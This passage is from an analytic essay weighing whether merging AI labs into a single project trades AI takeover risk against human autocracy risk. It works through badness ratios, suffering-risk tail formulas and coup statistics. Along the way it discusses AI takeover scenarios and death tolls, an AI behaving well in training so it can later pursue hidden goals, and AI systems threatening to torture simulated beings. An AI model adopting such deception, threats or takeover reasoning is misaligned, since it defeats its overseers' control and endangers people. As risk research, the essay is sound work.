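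The US government was supervising the companies more closely but had shown no sign of wanting to merge them. In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026), which soon told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). In early December the companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and to have an independent oversight committee that would be meeting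 by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

Davidson and Hadshar worry about a single project partly because it would be so close to the government. If closer supervision makes the companies more dependent on the White House even without a merger, the baseline h0 rises, and a later merger would add less to it.

The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs". No government appears to have adopted his proposal. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he fears that a few people will control everyone else, but he sees that danger in the companies' current owners. For someone who shares his distrust of them and trusts an elected government more, nationalization would lower the risk of autocracy, so Δh would be negative.

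## Arguments over whether AI takeover or human autocracy is worse

People who agree on every probability in the break-even rule can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the badness ratio r. Much of the public argument about r follows Tom Davidson's research note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025, revised that May) and the long discussion of it on LessWrong.

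Some limits on r, the loss from AI takeover divided by the loss from human autocracy, hold whichever side is right. If shared control is worth 1, an empty world is worth 0, and no future is worse than an empty world, then neither takeover can cause a loss greater than 1, so r can't be smaller than the loss from AI takeover. Someone who puts r at 0.5 must therefore believe that a world run by misaligned AI would keep at least half the value of shared control. And r can be above 2 only if autocracy keeps more than half of that value, however bad AI takeover would be.

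### Why a human ruler might be worse

Davidson first compares a randomly chosen person with a randomly chosen future AI system, and he expects the AI to have better values. Evolution favored selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and people still learn during their lives that some selfish behavior pays. AI developers train a model on text that contains plenty of cruelty, but they can then choose what to reward, and they reward answers that seem kind and helpful. They can also monitor its behavior constantly and look at its reasoning, which no society can do with its members.

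He sees a weakness in this argument, which is that once AI is better than people at a task, developers may unintentionally reward it for tricking them into thinking it did the job well. He hopes they can avoid this by bootstrapping, or using AI systems they already trust to check more capable ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought the problem was more basic. A capable enough AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behavior would help it reach a position where it could act on them. Training would then reward good and bad goals equally.

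Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be much worse than average, probably with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). They might be vengeful or sadistic, and some might not mind if humanity died out. But he adds that people with these traits often harm others because they benefit from it, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain.

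His other argument is that an AI system able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would probably avoid enormous mistakes. A human ruler might mishandle a threat from a rival power, or make a rash commitment that he then had to carry out. Davidson calls this "a very big deal", and in the original January version he compared it to politics, where he thinks competence often matters more than good values in a leader. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well, so the argument applies only to rulers who ignore good advice or never ask for it.

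### How selection can reverse the order

Most people and most AI systems would never seize power, so r depends on comparing only those that would. Davidson draws two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values, and a line that marks how bad an agent's values must be before it takes over. The AI curve is centered on better values but is wider, because people know roughly what humans want and very little about what future AI systems will want.

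AI systems could have better values than humans on average, while the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the humans who do. In an invented example, each agent's values get a score, with 0 for the average person and higher scores for better values. AI scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, human scores follow one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only agents that score below −1 seize power. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean for both groups, so about 16% of each group would seize power. In a normal distribution, the cases below that threshold average about 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. The AI systems that seize power therefore average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.05, and the humans who do average about −1.53.

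The result depends on how much human values vary. If their standard deviation is also 2, the line below which people would seize power is half a standard deviation below the human mean, so 31% of people would seize power, and their average is −2.28. The humans who take over are then worse than the AI systems. Davidson thinks human values vary massively and that the worst people may be very far from the average.

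### Whether bad values lead to takeover

Davidson also doubts that the line is the right way to think about it. In his view, whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on how strongly it is committed to cooperation, the law and other people's freedom. Its long-term goals matter less, because any agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over, even if the results it wants are good. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control and correction. It would be weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals, since corrigibility might be harder to teach than good goals.

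The example can include this by having a separate trait, restraint, decide who takes over. The least restrained 16% of each group seize power, and restraint is correlated with good values. A correlation of 1 gives the original result. At 0.3, the values of the agents that seize power average only 0.46 spreads below their group's mean.

The table also converts the scores into r using another invented number, a score of 2 for shared control. The human spread is 1 unless the table gives a different figure.

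| Who seizes power | AI average | Human average | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with values below −1 | −2.05 | −1.53 | 1.15 |
| Agents with values below −1, human spread 2 | −2.05 | −2.28 | 0.95 |
| The least restrained 16%, correlation 0.3 in both groups | 0.08 | −0.46 | 0.78 |
| The least restrained 16%, correlation 0.3 for AI and 0.7 for humans | 0.08 | −1.07 | 0.62 |

If the correlation is the same for AI systems and humans, the AI systems that take over have better values than the humans who do, as long as the correlation is below about 0.66. The correlation could easily be higher for humans, as in the last row. A person who becomes a dictator has to betray nearly everyone who trusted him, while an AI system with decent goals but no respect for human control might take over because it expected to do good.

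### Goals that people would not recognize

AI values might be too strange to place on a scale from good to bad human values. The January version of Davidson's summary said that an AI might "do nothing of value" and that a human was less likely to. Davidson doubts that this would happen. He argues that the world divides naturally into broad concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so AI would probably care about things people understand.

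Davidson's most serious counterpoint to his own argument is that developers, as they run out of internet text, may rely more on automatically scored tasks, such as games, programming and AI research. He says this might produce drives such as a liking for well-organized code and an aversion to a clock that shows a task running late. An AI that ruled the world with mostly these drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people. He still expects such systems to care somewhat about people, because some of their training would reward kindness. Systems that work in counseling or education would probably get more of that training than systems that run warehouses. He suggests training programming systems in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where reviewers would sometimes check whether they had behaved well.

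The commenter evhub agreed with Davidson's view, provided developers kept to training on text plus a small amount of training on human feedback. He expected them to move to much more reinforcement learning based on outcomes, which he thought would make the view wrong. Another commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that reinforcement learning often produces goals the trainers never intended. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system learned instead, such as identifying rulers when they wanted it to identify tumors.

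Someone replied that this isn't evidence for alien goals, since a mistaken goal can still be understandable. But the same person mentioned some evidence against Davidson's claim that people and AI systems learn the same concepts. Researchers have tried replacing part of a neural network with something that follows a plain-language description of what the part does, and the replacement doesn't work well, which suggests that the network's concepts don't match human ones very closely. The critic accepted the correction and said it was only his intuition that mistaken goals would become harder to understand in more complex systems.

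If an AI's goals were completely alien, its takeover would destroy all the value of shared control, but r, the ratio of that loss to the loss from autocracy, would still depend on the dictator. If autocracy loses half the value, r is 2. With the same dictator, r is 1.2 if the AI's goals are human enough to keep 40% of the value.

### Deaths in an AI takeover

For people who care mainly about those alive today, r depends largely on how many would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He considers three causes:

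- **Industrial expansion.** AI systems that built as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AI had no reason at all to keep people alive. But keeping them alive would probably cost less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference might be enough. He thinks it about 70% likely that such a preference exists and is enough. Allowing for stronger preferences too, he estimates that this cause would kill about 30% of people in expectation and carry a 15% chance of extinction.
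- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might make it easier to seize power or keep it. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- **A wish to kill or transform people.** He finds this unlikely, with an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

A commenter on the notes accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Making an AI care in a way people would recognize requires a lot of alignment work to go well, and if it had gone that well, the AI probably would not have taken over.

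A rough calculation shows how r, the loss from AI takeover divided by the loss from human autocracy, depends on the takeover's death toll. It counts each death as the loss of a whole life, and assumes that survivors of an AI takeover lose half the value of their lives, while a human autocracy kills 10% of people and leaves the survivors with a loss of a quarter. The figures for survivors and for autocracy are invented. The loss from autocracy is then 0.325 of the total value of everyone's lives. If half of all people die in the AI takeover, the loss is 0.75 and r is 2.3. With 25% deaths r is 1.9, and with 90% it is 2.9.

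Greenblatt doesn't think moving between 25% and 90% should change most people's decisions. For a merger, it would raise the maximum concentration risk the project can acceptably add by about half, but only for people who judge outcomes by what happens to those alive today.

### Whether a dictator would keep other people

A common reason to prefer a human ruler is that almost nobody wants humanity to die out. The critic who raised the problem of unintended goals argued that an AI's goals are unpredictable and could easily lead to extinction, whereas people who are fed and safe mostly want something from others, whether love or fear, and so need other people to exist.

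A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that no human has ever had as much power as AI could give a dictator. Past conquerors needed followers, which is partly why they treated some people well. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions. The commenter thought Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AI systems he liked better. Any survivors would have had so little power that the outcome would be ethically much like extinction. An uncaring dictator might also prefer AI companions, since developers could make them funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

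The critic still thought the two outcomes were extremely different, because a terrible regime that leaves people alive can change, whereas extinction is permanent. A third commenter added that a human ruler can die or be persuaded to change his mind, and is more likely than an AI to value other people for their own sake. Someone objected that a dictator would ask a superintelligent AI how to secure his power.

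A chance of recovery raises r because it lowers the average loss from autocracy. Suppose AI takeover loses 0.8 and autocracy loses 0.5, so r is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A 30% chance that the regime eventually gives way to a future as good as shared control would lower the average loss from autocracy to 0.35 and raise r to 2.3. But human autocracy here means lasting control, which excludes regimes that soon collapse. Lowering both the probability of autocracy and its badness because dictatorships tend to end would therefore count the same reason twice.

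*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes a problem it calls human non-alignment, in which people who agree about what would be good in today's world might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. A well-meaning dictator with unusual ideas could therefore lose much of the value of shared control.

### Who controls the far future

Some people think deaths and extinction are not the main issue. Greenblatt explained this view in a reply to Barnett (2023) in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* He cares mostly about how whoever is in charge uses the vast resources of the far future. He thinks an AI takeover probably wouldn't cause extinction, and wouldn't be much worse if it did.

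Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of a future under human control, while intelligent aliens might achieve 50% to 90%. He rated AI lower because a takeover is evidence that its makers failed to give it the values they wanted. Barnett suspected that people like Greenblatt are biased toward evolved, biological beings. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argued that even unaligned AI would probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, so he was happy to give it some control of the future. But when Greenblatt asked him for numbers, Barnett's estimate was close to Greenblatt's. He put unaligned AI built immediately at 15% of the value of aligned AI built immediately, though he had not thought much about the exact figures.

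Barnett later distinguished AI systems that seize power by force, which he considers bad, from AI systems that gain power gradually through legal rights and trade, which he expects to be good or at least neutral. Only seizing power by force counts as AI takeover here, because the gradual gain happens with people's consent.

Calculating r from Greenblatt's range also requires an estimate of how much value autocracy keeps. If "human control" means shared control, AI takeover loses 70% to 90% of the value. Then r is 7 to 9 if autocracy keeps 90% of the value, 1.4 to 1.8 if it keeps 50%, and 0.8 to 1.0 if it keeps 10%.

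One LessWrong commenter thought that even cruel rulers rarely have strong wishes about other galaxies, so people near a dictator would suffer but most of the universe would be pretty good. On this view, AI takeover is many times worse than human dictatorship. Someone replied that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a determined power-seeker would convert all the matter he could reach into resources for keeping himself alive. That would make the two outcomes about equally bad.

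### Approximate values of r

None of these people states a value of r, so the figures in the table are rough translations of their positions, which they might not accept. Only the AI takeover percentages in the Greenblatt and Barnett rows are their own. Those two rows also assume that autocracy keeps half the value of shared control.

| Position | Approximate r |
|---|---|
| Davidson leans toward thinking AI takeover is less bad | 0.7 to 1 |
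| A dictator without constraints might be as bad as extinction (LessWrong commenter) | 1 |
| AI and human takeovers have similar ranges of outcomes (LessWrong commenter) | 1 |
| AI takeover keeps 10% to 30% of the value (Greenblatt) | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Unaligned AI keeps 15% of the value (Barnett) | 1.7 |
| AI goals are close to random and everyone dies, while autocracy keeps half the value (LessWrong commenter on AI; half is an assumption) | 2 |
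| Extinction is uniquely bad and a dictatorship might improve (LessWrong critic) | 3 or more |

The same arguments can lead people to different values of r. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* found Davidson's points reasonable but still thought, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation, which puts r somewhat above 1. In the worked example, where a single project removes 5 points of AI takeover risk, the project breaks even if it adds 4 points of autocracy risk at an r of 0.8, or 15 points at an r of 3.

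### Why the takeovers that a merger prevents may not be average

These values describe average takeovers, but a merger changes only some of them, and the near misses it prevents may be milder than most.

Evhub distinguishes worlds where alignment is easy from worlds where it is hard, which shows how large the difference could be. He thinks the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely AI takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be. Suppose three kinds of world are equally likely, with these invented figures.

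| Difficulty of alignment | Chance of AI takeover | Loss if it happens | Risk that a merger removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 0.4 | 1 point |
| Medium | 40% | 0.7 | 15 points |
| Hard | 95% | 1.0 | 2 points |

The average AI takeover causes a loss of 0.89, because most takeovers happen where alignment is hard. The average takeover that the merger prevents would cause a loss of only 0.72, because extra safety work makes the most difference in the medium case. If autocracy causes a loss of 0.5, then r, the takeover loss divided by the autocracy loss, is 1.4 for the merger instead of 1.8. If the merger reduced takeover risk by 2 points in the medium case and 15 in the hard one, for example because only a very long pause helps, r would be about 1.9.

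Takeover by a nearly aligned AI may be as bad as takeover by a badly misaligned one. The critic who argued that training can't distinguish good goals from bad ones expects a capable AI's goals to be almost random unless alignment fully succeeds.

Safety work could also make any AI takeover that still happens less bad, a benefit that Δa does not include. Suppose a merger leaves a 15% chance of AI takeover but lowers the loss from a takeover from 0.9 to 0.8. That reduces expected loss by 0.015, enough to offset 3 percentage points of added autocracy risk if the loss from autocracy is 0.5.

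The autocracies that a merger adds may also differ from the average. In the selection example, suppose a single project makes seizing power so easy that anyone with values below 0 would do it, instead of only those below −1. Half of all people would then take the chance. The additional autocrats would be more ordinary people, with values between −1 and 0, and would average −0.46, compared with −1.53 for those below −1. With shared control at a score of 2 and AI takeover at −2.05, r for these added autocracies is about 1.65 instead of 1.15. This assumes that the project's leaders are a random sample of people, but the job might attract the kind of person Davidson fears most.

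## Outcomes worse than extinction and their effect on the trade

The estimates of r so far rest on the assumption that no future is worse than an empty world, which limits how bad a dictatorship can be counted as being. But a future in which vast numbers of beings suffer terribly without relief might be worse than one in which nobody exists. If human autocracy could lead to such a future, even a small chance of it might make human autocracy worse than an AI takeover.

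Researchers call these dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 definition of them as events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Such suffering could be deliberate, a side effect of some huge project, or the result of natural processes. An episode description for the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* places these outcomes on a severity scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which rates extinction as "terminal" and worse futures as "hellish".

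Not everyone thinks such futures matter much to the comparison. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter wrote that extinction by AI can be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering. The critic who stressed that a bad regime can improve replied to someone else that almost nothing is as bad as extinction, apart from eternal torture in simulations. Both accept that a future can have negative value, so they disagree about how likely one is.

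### The tail formula

Suppose AI takeover is worth 0 and an ordinary autocracy is worth 0.5. Suppose also that an autocracy has a probability q of producing a future worth −M. Shared control is worth 1, so M = 10 means that the terrible future is ten times as bad as shared control is good. The expected value of autocracy is then

(1 − q) × 0.5 − q × M = 0.5 − q × (M + 0.5)

Autocracy and AI takeover are equally bad when this is zero, which happens at

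q = 0.5 / (M + 0.5)

The loss from autocracy is 1 minus its expected value, so the badness ratio is

r = 1 / [0.5 + q × (M + 0.5)]

Without the tail, r is 2, and the project in the worked example may add 10 points of autocracy risk. The table shows how the tail affects both numbers.

| M | q at which the takeovers are equally bad | r if q is 1% | Most Δh allowed (points) | r if q is 10% | Most Δh allowed (points) |
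|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.94 | 9.7 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.65 | 8.3 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.66 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

If M is 1, the tail hardly matters unless it is very likely. If M is 100, a 1% tail reduces the acceptable increase in concentration risk from the project by two-thirds. With a large enough tail, r can fall below c, the chance of autocracy in worlds without AI takeover, and preventing AI takeover then does harm. In the worked example, where c is 5% with several projects, r falls to 0.049 when M = 1,000 and q = 2%.

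An AI takeover could also lead to a terrible future. If it does so with probability p, and is otherwise worth 0, its loss is 1 + pM and the ratio becomes

r = (1 + p × M) / [0.5 + q × (M + 0.5)]

With M = 100 and q = 1%, a p of 0.5% brings r back to 1, and a p of 1% brings it to 1.33. Autocracy is the worse outcome only if q exceeds p by more than about 0.5/M, or half a percentage point when M is 100. As M grows, the other terms in the formula matter less and less, and r approaches p/q. For people who care mostly about avoiding the worst futures, the choice between the two takeovers therefore depends on which is more likely to lead to one.

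### Rulers who want others to suffer

The simplest route to an outcome worse than extinction is a ruler who enjoys cruelty. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, add sadism to the three dark triad traits that Davidson expects in people who seize power. They argue that these traits often come with an obsession with power and may help people get it. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI and an immortal digital copy of his mind, and with nobody left to keep his cruelty in check.

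They call the links between malevolent leaders and the broader risks they list, such as war and weakened institutions, "fairly weak", and note that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. Their case about advanced technology rests on reasoning about what a sadist could do with it.

Ideology is a separate motive. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that builds on the earlier work, defines a fanatic by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. A malevolent person is usually self-interested, and others might be able to buy him off, but a fanatic may sacrifice himself for the cause and may regard any compromise as betrayal. He may also believe that his enemies deserve to suffer, which would make their pain a goal as well as a way of frightening others into obedience.

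The essay includes a survey on this last point. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question asked whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. These respondents made up 11% to 14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreement with the question about hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

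These percentages are much too high to use as q, because answers to abstract questions poorly predict what people would do, many respondents contradicted themselves, and the online samples did not represent their countries. The survey does suggest that the wish isn't limited to a few exceptionally cruel people. If rulers resembled the American and British respondents, about 12% would have this wish, and if one in ten of those acted on it, q would be 1.2%. Autocracy would then be worse than AI takeover for any M above about 41. Real dictators might be worse than the respondents, as the correlation with sadism suggests, but they might also lose interest in their enemies once they were safe.

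Religion and politics can both supply the motive for eternal punishment. According to the essay, no serious theologian has ever proposed that people build a hell, and most believers would think the idea blasphemous. The danger would come from a ruler who misread his scriptures or used them as an excuse. Secular regimes could punish traitors or class enemies this way. Some respondents in Britain and China wanted eternal punishment, even though most people there are not religious.

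In the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a defender of the essay distinguished fanatical rulers from "pure conquerors", who want power for its own sake. A conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and might be open to reflection and compromise. On this view, most autocracies carry almost no risk of an outcome worse than extinction, and q is roughly the share of autocrats who are fanatical or malevolent, multiplied by the chance that one of them acts on it.

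Obedient AI does not remove the danger, since it would carry out the ruler's wishes. Some proposals would have AI serve what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer. According to the essay, this probably would not help with a fanatic, whose deepest wish may be to have his beliefs confirmed. The essay also describes an extremely sycophantic AI that builds a heaven and a hell without being told to, because its religious user expects them to exist.

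Davidson takes a clearer position on this than on the overall comparison. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, he thinks that people are more likely than AI to do evil out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien goals would have neither motive, and developers would try not to train either into their systems. If he is right, q is larger than p for this route.

### How a merger could change the kind of ruler

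The formula so far uses the same q for one project as for several, but a merger could change who ends up in charge. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people with dark traits are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. A single project with control over the most powerful AI would be especially attractive to people with those traits.

A merger might also lower q. Fanatics have an advantage in violent coups because they will kill and die for their cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that AI could let people seize power by manipulation, with little bloodshed, which would open the way to less extreme people. If a merged project made a coup easy, a larger share of the resulting autocrats would be ordinary opportunists.

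These effects matter more than they might seem, because a change in q also applies to the autocracies that would have happened anyway. In the worked example with M = 100, the project can add at most 3.3 points of autocracy risk if q is 1% under both arrangements. That limit drops to 0.4 points if q is 2% with one project and 1% with several, and rises to 7 points if q is instead 0.5% with one project.

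Screening the leaders could lower q, and would be easier to arrange for one project than for a whole industry. Althaus and Baumann propose such screening for people in powerful positions, including heads of government and chief executives. But current tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, and an intelligent, self-controlled person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues instead, and developing measures that are hard to manipulate. Screening the project's director would still leave the risk from a president who controls the project and isn't tested.

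### Conflict, threats and nearly right goals

AI systems that aren't cruel could still cause enormous suffering by making threats. Suppose one system wants resources that belong to another, and the second cares about the welfare of conscious beings. The first can threaten to create such beings and torture them unless it gets the resources. If the second refuses, the first may carry out the threat so that its future threats are believed. If each misjudges what the other will accept, they could cause great harm that neither wanted.

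Traits that make this more likely include spite, a taste for risk, a tendency to punish wrongdoers harshly and a lack of skill at calming disputes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds most of them in human fanatics and raises concerns about powerful AI that shares them. Althaus and Baumann add that an AI could pick up its maker's willingness to make threats. But p would be low if Davidson is right that an AI able to take over would avoid enormous mistakes.

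If one AI system took over everything, it would have no rival on Earth to threaten, so p is higher if several systems with different goals share control. Several projects are more likely to produce such a group than a single project is. Suppose a merger lowers p from 0.5% to 0.25% at M = 100. In the worked example, the merger also cuts the risk of AI takeover by 5 points, to 15%. The lower p makes the remaining risk less harmful, which adds half as much benefit as the 5-point cut.

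An AI whose goals are almost right could produce a future much better or much worse than an empty world, because its goals resemble human ones and that future would contain minds. For example, an AI that had learned to value conscious life, but not that the life should be free of pain, would create huge numbers of beings and might make them miserable. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might instead fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing, which is no worse than an empty world.

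The earlier suggestion was that the takeovers a merger prevents are milder than average because they are near misses. If near misses carry the largest tail risk of outcomes worse than extinction, preventing them could be worth more. But safety work that improves an AI's goals without preventing the takeover could then do harm. Suppose a merger shifts 5 of the remaining 15 points of takeover risk from an alien AI, whose takeover is worth 0, to a nearly aligned one. The nearly aligned AI has a 99% chance of creating a future worth 0.3 and a 1% chance of creating one worth −100, so its expected value is about −0.7. The shift is as bad as 3.5 extra points of alien takeover risk, and at r = 2 it lowers the limit on added autocracy risk from 10 points to 3.

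Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, judge that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. That judgment covers all routes to such outcomes together, so it can't determine whether p or q is larger. They also argue that superintelligent AI could help avoid these outcomes, which is a reason to want it both aligned and controlled by decent people.

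### Threats among many powers

Shared control can also go badly. If power stays spread among several governments or companies with very advanced AI, they could threaten one another for as long as they exist, and one of them might be run by fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a lasting standoff of this kind as plausible, and cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave several powers standing. Advanced weapons might favor defenders, as nuclear weapons already do, and AI could help each regime suppress its own people. Other countries might not intervene, because of the cost or a strong norm against interfering abroad. Fanatics who permanently held 1% of the reachable universe could still cause vast suffering.

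The essay gives several reasons why negotiating with fanatics fails. They overestimate their chances in a war, and they treat some goals as sacred and won't trade them for anything. People also believe their threats more readily than their promises, so a victim will believe a fanatic who threatens to kill him but not one who promises to spare him in exchange for help.

A single project might reduce this danger by removing the parties who could threaten one another. This benefit would belong in e, the term in the break-even rule for effects other than the two takeovers. Suppose that in worlds with shared control, which have a probability of about 0.75, a merger lowers the chance of a −100 future from 0.2% to 0.1%. Since falling from 1 to −100 is a loss of 101, the merger saves 0.75 × 0.001 × 101, or about 0.076. That equals 7.6 points of AI takeover risk, more than the 5 points that the project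 removes directly. With r = 2, the project could then add about 25 points of autocracy risk and still break even, instead of 10. With r = 0.66, the value when autocracy itself has a 1% chance of a −100 future, it could add about 8.

A merger of Western companies probably would not do much to reduce threats between powers, because those powers are mostly states that would still exist. The essay names three states that are clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), and considers it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. The larger rivals would remain, and a merged project might make them more hostile. A worldwide project could do more, but a dictator who captured it would face no outside power. The essay also warns that trying to strip fanatics of power at any cost could start the conflict that people fear.

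### How large M can be

M depends on how intense the suffering is, how many beings it affects, and how much a bad life counts against a good one. People who think good and bad are symmetric hold that the worst possible future is as bad as the best possible one is good. Even on this view, M can exceed 1, because shared control may be worth far less than the best possible future. In the Forethought calculation described earlier, a surviving civilization achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If shared control is worth that much, the worst future has an M of 10 on the symmetric view, and the takeovers are equally bad when q is 4.8%.

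Other people think that suffering matters more than happiness. Few would accept a day of the worst torture for a day of the greatest joy, and some would not accept it even for a year of that joy. On that view M could be 100 or far higher. The usual reply is that evolution made human pain stronger than human pleasure, and that future minds could have joys as intense as any agony.

The share of resources that a dictator uses to cause suffering matters just as much. Suppose a universe devoted entirely to torture would have an M of 100, and the rest of the dictator's world is an ordinary autocracy worth 0.5. If he uses 0.01% of his resources for torture, the future as a whole is still worth about 0.49. At 0.5% it is worth about zero, and at 10% it is worth about −9.6.

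The share probably depends on the motive. A limited number of victims can satisfy a sadist, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a galaxy or two would satisfy most people's selfish desires. Moral desires can keep growing with available resources, so a fanatic who saw punishment as a duty might never think he had done enough. Ordinary cruelty therefore gives a larger q and a small M, while fanatical punishment could give a smaller q and an M large enough to dominate the calculation.

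Someone who is unsure about M should average the losses, as with the other uncertainties about value. Suppose q is 1% and M is equally likely to be 1 or 100. The loss from autocracy is about 0.52 if M is 1 and 1.51 if M is 100. The average is 1.01, which gives an r of about 1, roughly half what it would be if M were known to be 1.

### Whether small probabilities should decide

At M = 100 and q = 0.5%, the two takeovers are equally bad, and the project in the worked example breaks even if it adds 5 percentage points of autocracy risk. Those 5 points include a 1 in 4,000 chance of the terrible future, which accounts for half of the added loss. Many people find it hard to accept that something so unlikely should count for as much as all the ordinary dictatorships combined.

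Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough loss matters however improbable it is. One argument for it proceeds in small steps. Someone might well prefer a certain loss of 1 to a 99% chance of losing 10. By the same reasoning, he should prefer that gamble to one with 99% of its probability and ten times its loss. After a thousand such steps, the probability is about 0.004% and the loss is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. If each preference is right and preferences are consistent, he should accept the certain loss to avoid that tiny chance. To refuse, he has to pick a step at which a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the loss, and no step looks like the right one.

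Critics reply that a rule with this result lets whoever imagines the worst scenario control the decision. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. No evidence can distinguish a q of 0.1% from one of 1%, but at M = 100, r is 1.67 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Because p is just as uncertain, a person who decides based on the tails may be guessing whether p or q is larger.

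One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a thousand. Whether a terrible outcome counts then depends on how someone describes the risk. An autocracy has a 0.5% chance of turning out terribly, which is above this cutoff, but the merger adds only a one in 4,000 chance of a terrible autocracy, which is below it.

The philosophical dispute matters most at extreme values of M. A chance of 0.5% or 5% isn't tiny, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. At M = 10,000, the takeovers are equally bad when q is 0.005%, and the comparison then depends on whether to count probabilities that small.

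### Limits on badness and aversion to risk

Another way to keep tails from dominating is to put a floor under the value of any future. If the floor is −10, a future that would otherwise be worth −100 or −1,000 counts as −10. The q at which the takeovers are equally bad is then at least 4.8%. With a floor of −1 it is at least 33%, and few people would think autocracy is that likely to end in the worst way.

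Someone who uses the floor has no reason to prefer a small hell to one ten times as large, once both are at the floor. A softer version avoids this problem by letting extra suffering count for less and less, but never for nothing. Any limit still needs an independent justification, and choosing −10 because it gives a sensible answer about mergers would be circular.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. A common model starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. This makes a small chance of the worst outcome count about double. In the worked example with M = 100 and q = 1%, risk aversion lowers the limit on added autocracy risk from 3.3 points to 2.9. The change is modest because the same weighting makes AI takeover and ordinary autocracy count about 1.6 times as much. Without the tail, risk aversion would raise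 the limit from 10 points to 10.6.

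## What history shows about autocrats and state-run projects

Political scientists have catalogued hundreds of coups and dictatorships, which provide evidence about both how likely human autocracy is and how much would be lost under it. Evidence about whether a single project would be safer has to come from a handful of state programs, most of them nuclear or biological.

### How often people seize power

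The largest registry of coups, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters who went beyond planning succeeded 54% of the time. The total depends on the definition. The political scientists Powell and Thyne count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their data contain 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024, according to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. If the world had about 150 countries in an average year, the average country had roughly a 2% chance of a successful coup each year.

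Countries differ widely from this average. According to 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely slide all the way to dictatorship. Younger democracies are more fragile. *Re: Russia*, citing a paper by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, reports that 50 of the 110 countries that began to democratize between 1970 and 2024 had returned to autocratic rule by the end of that period.

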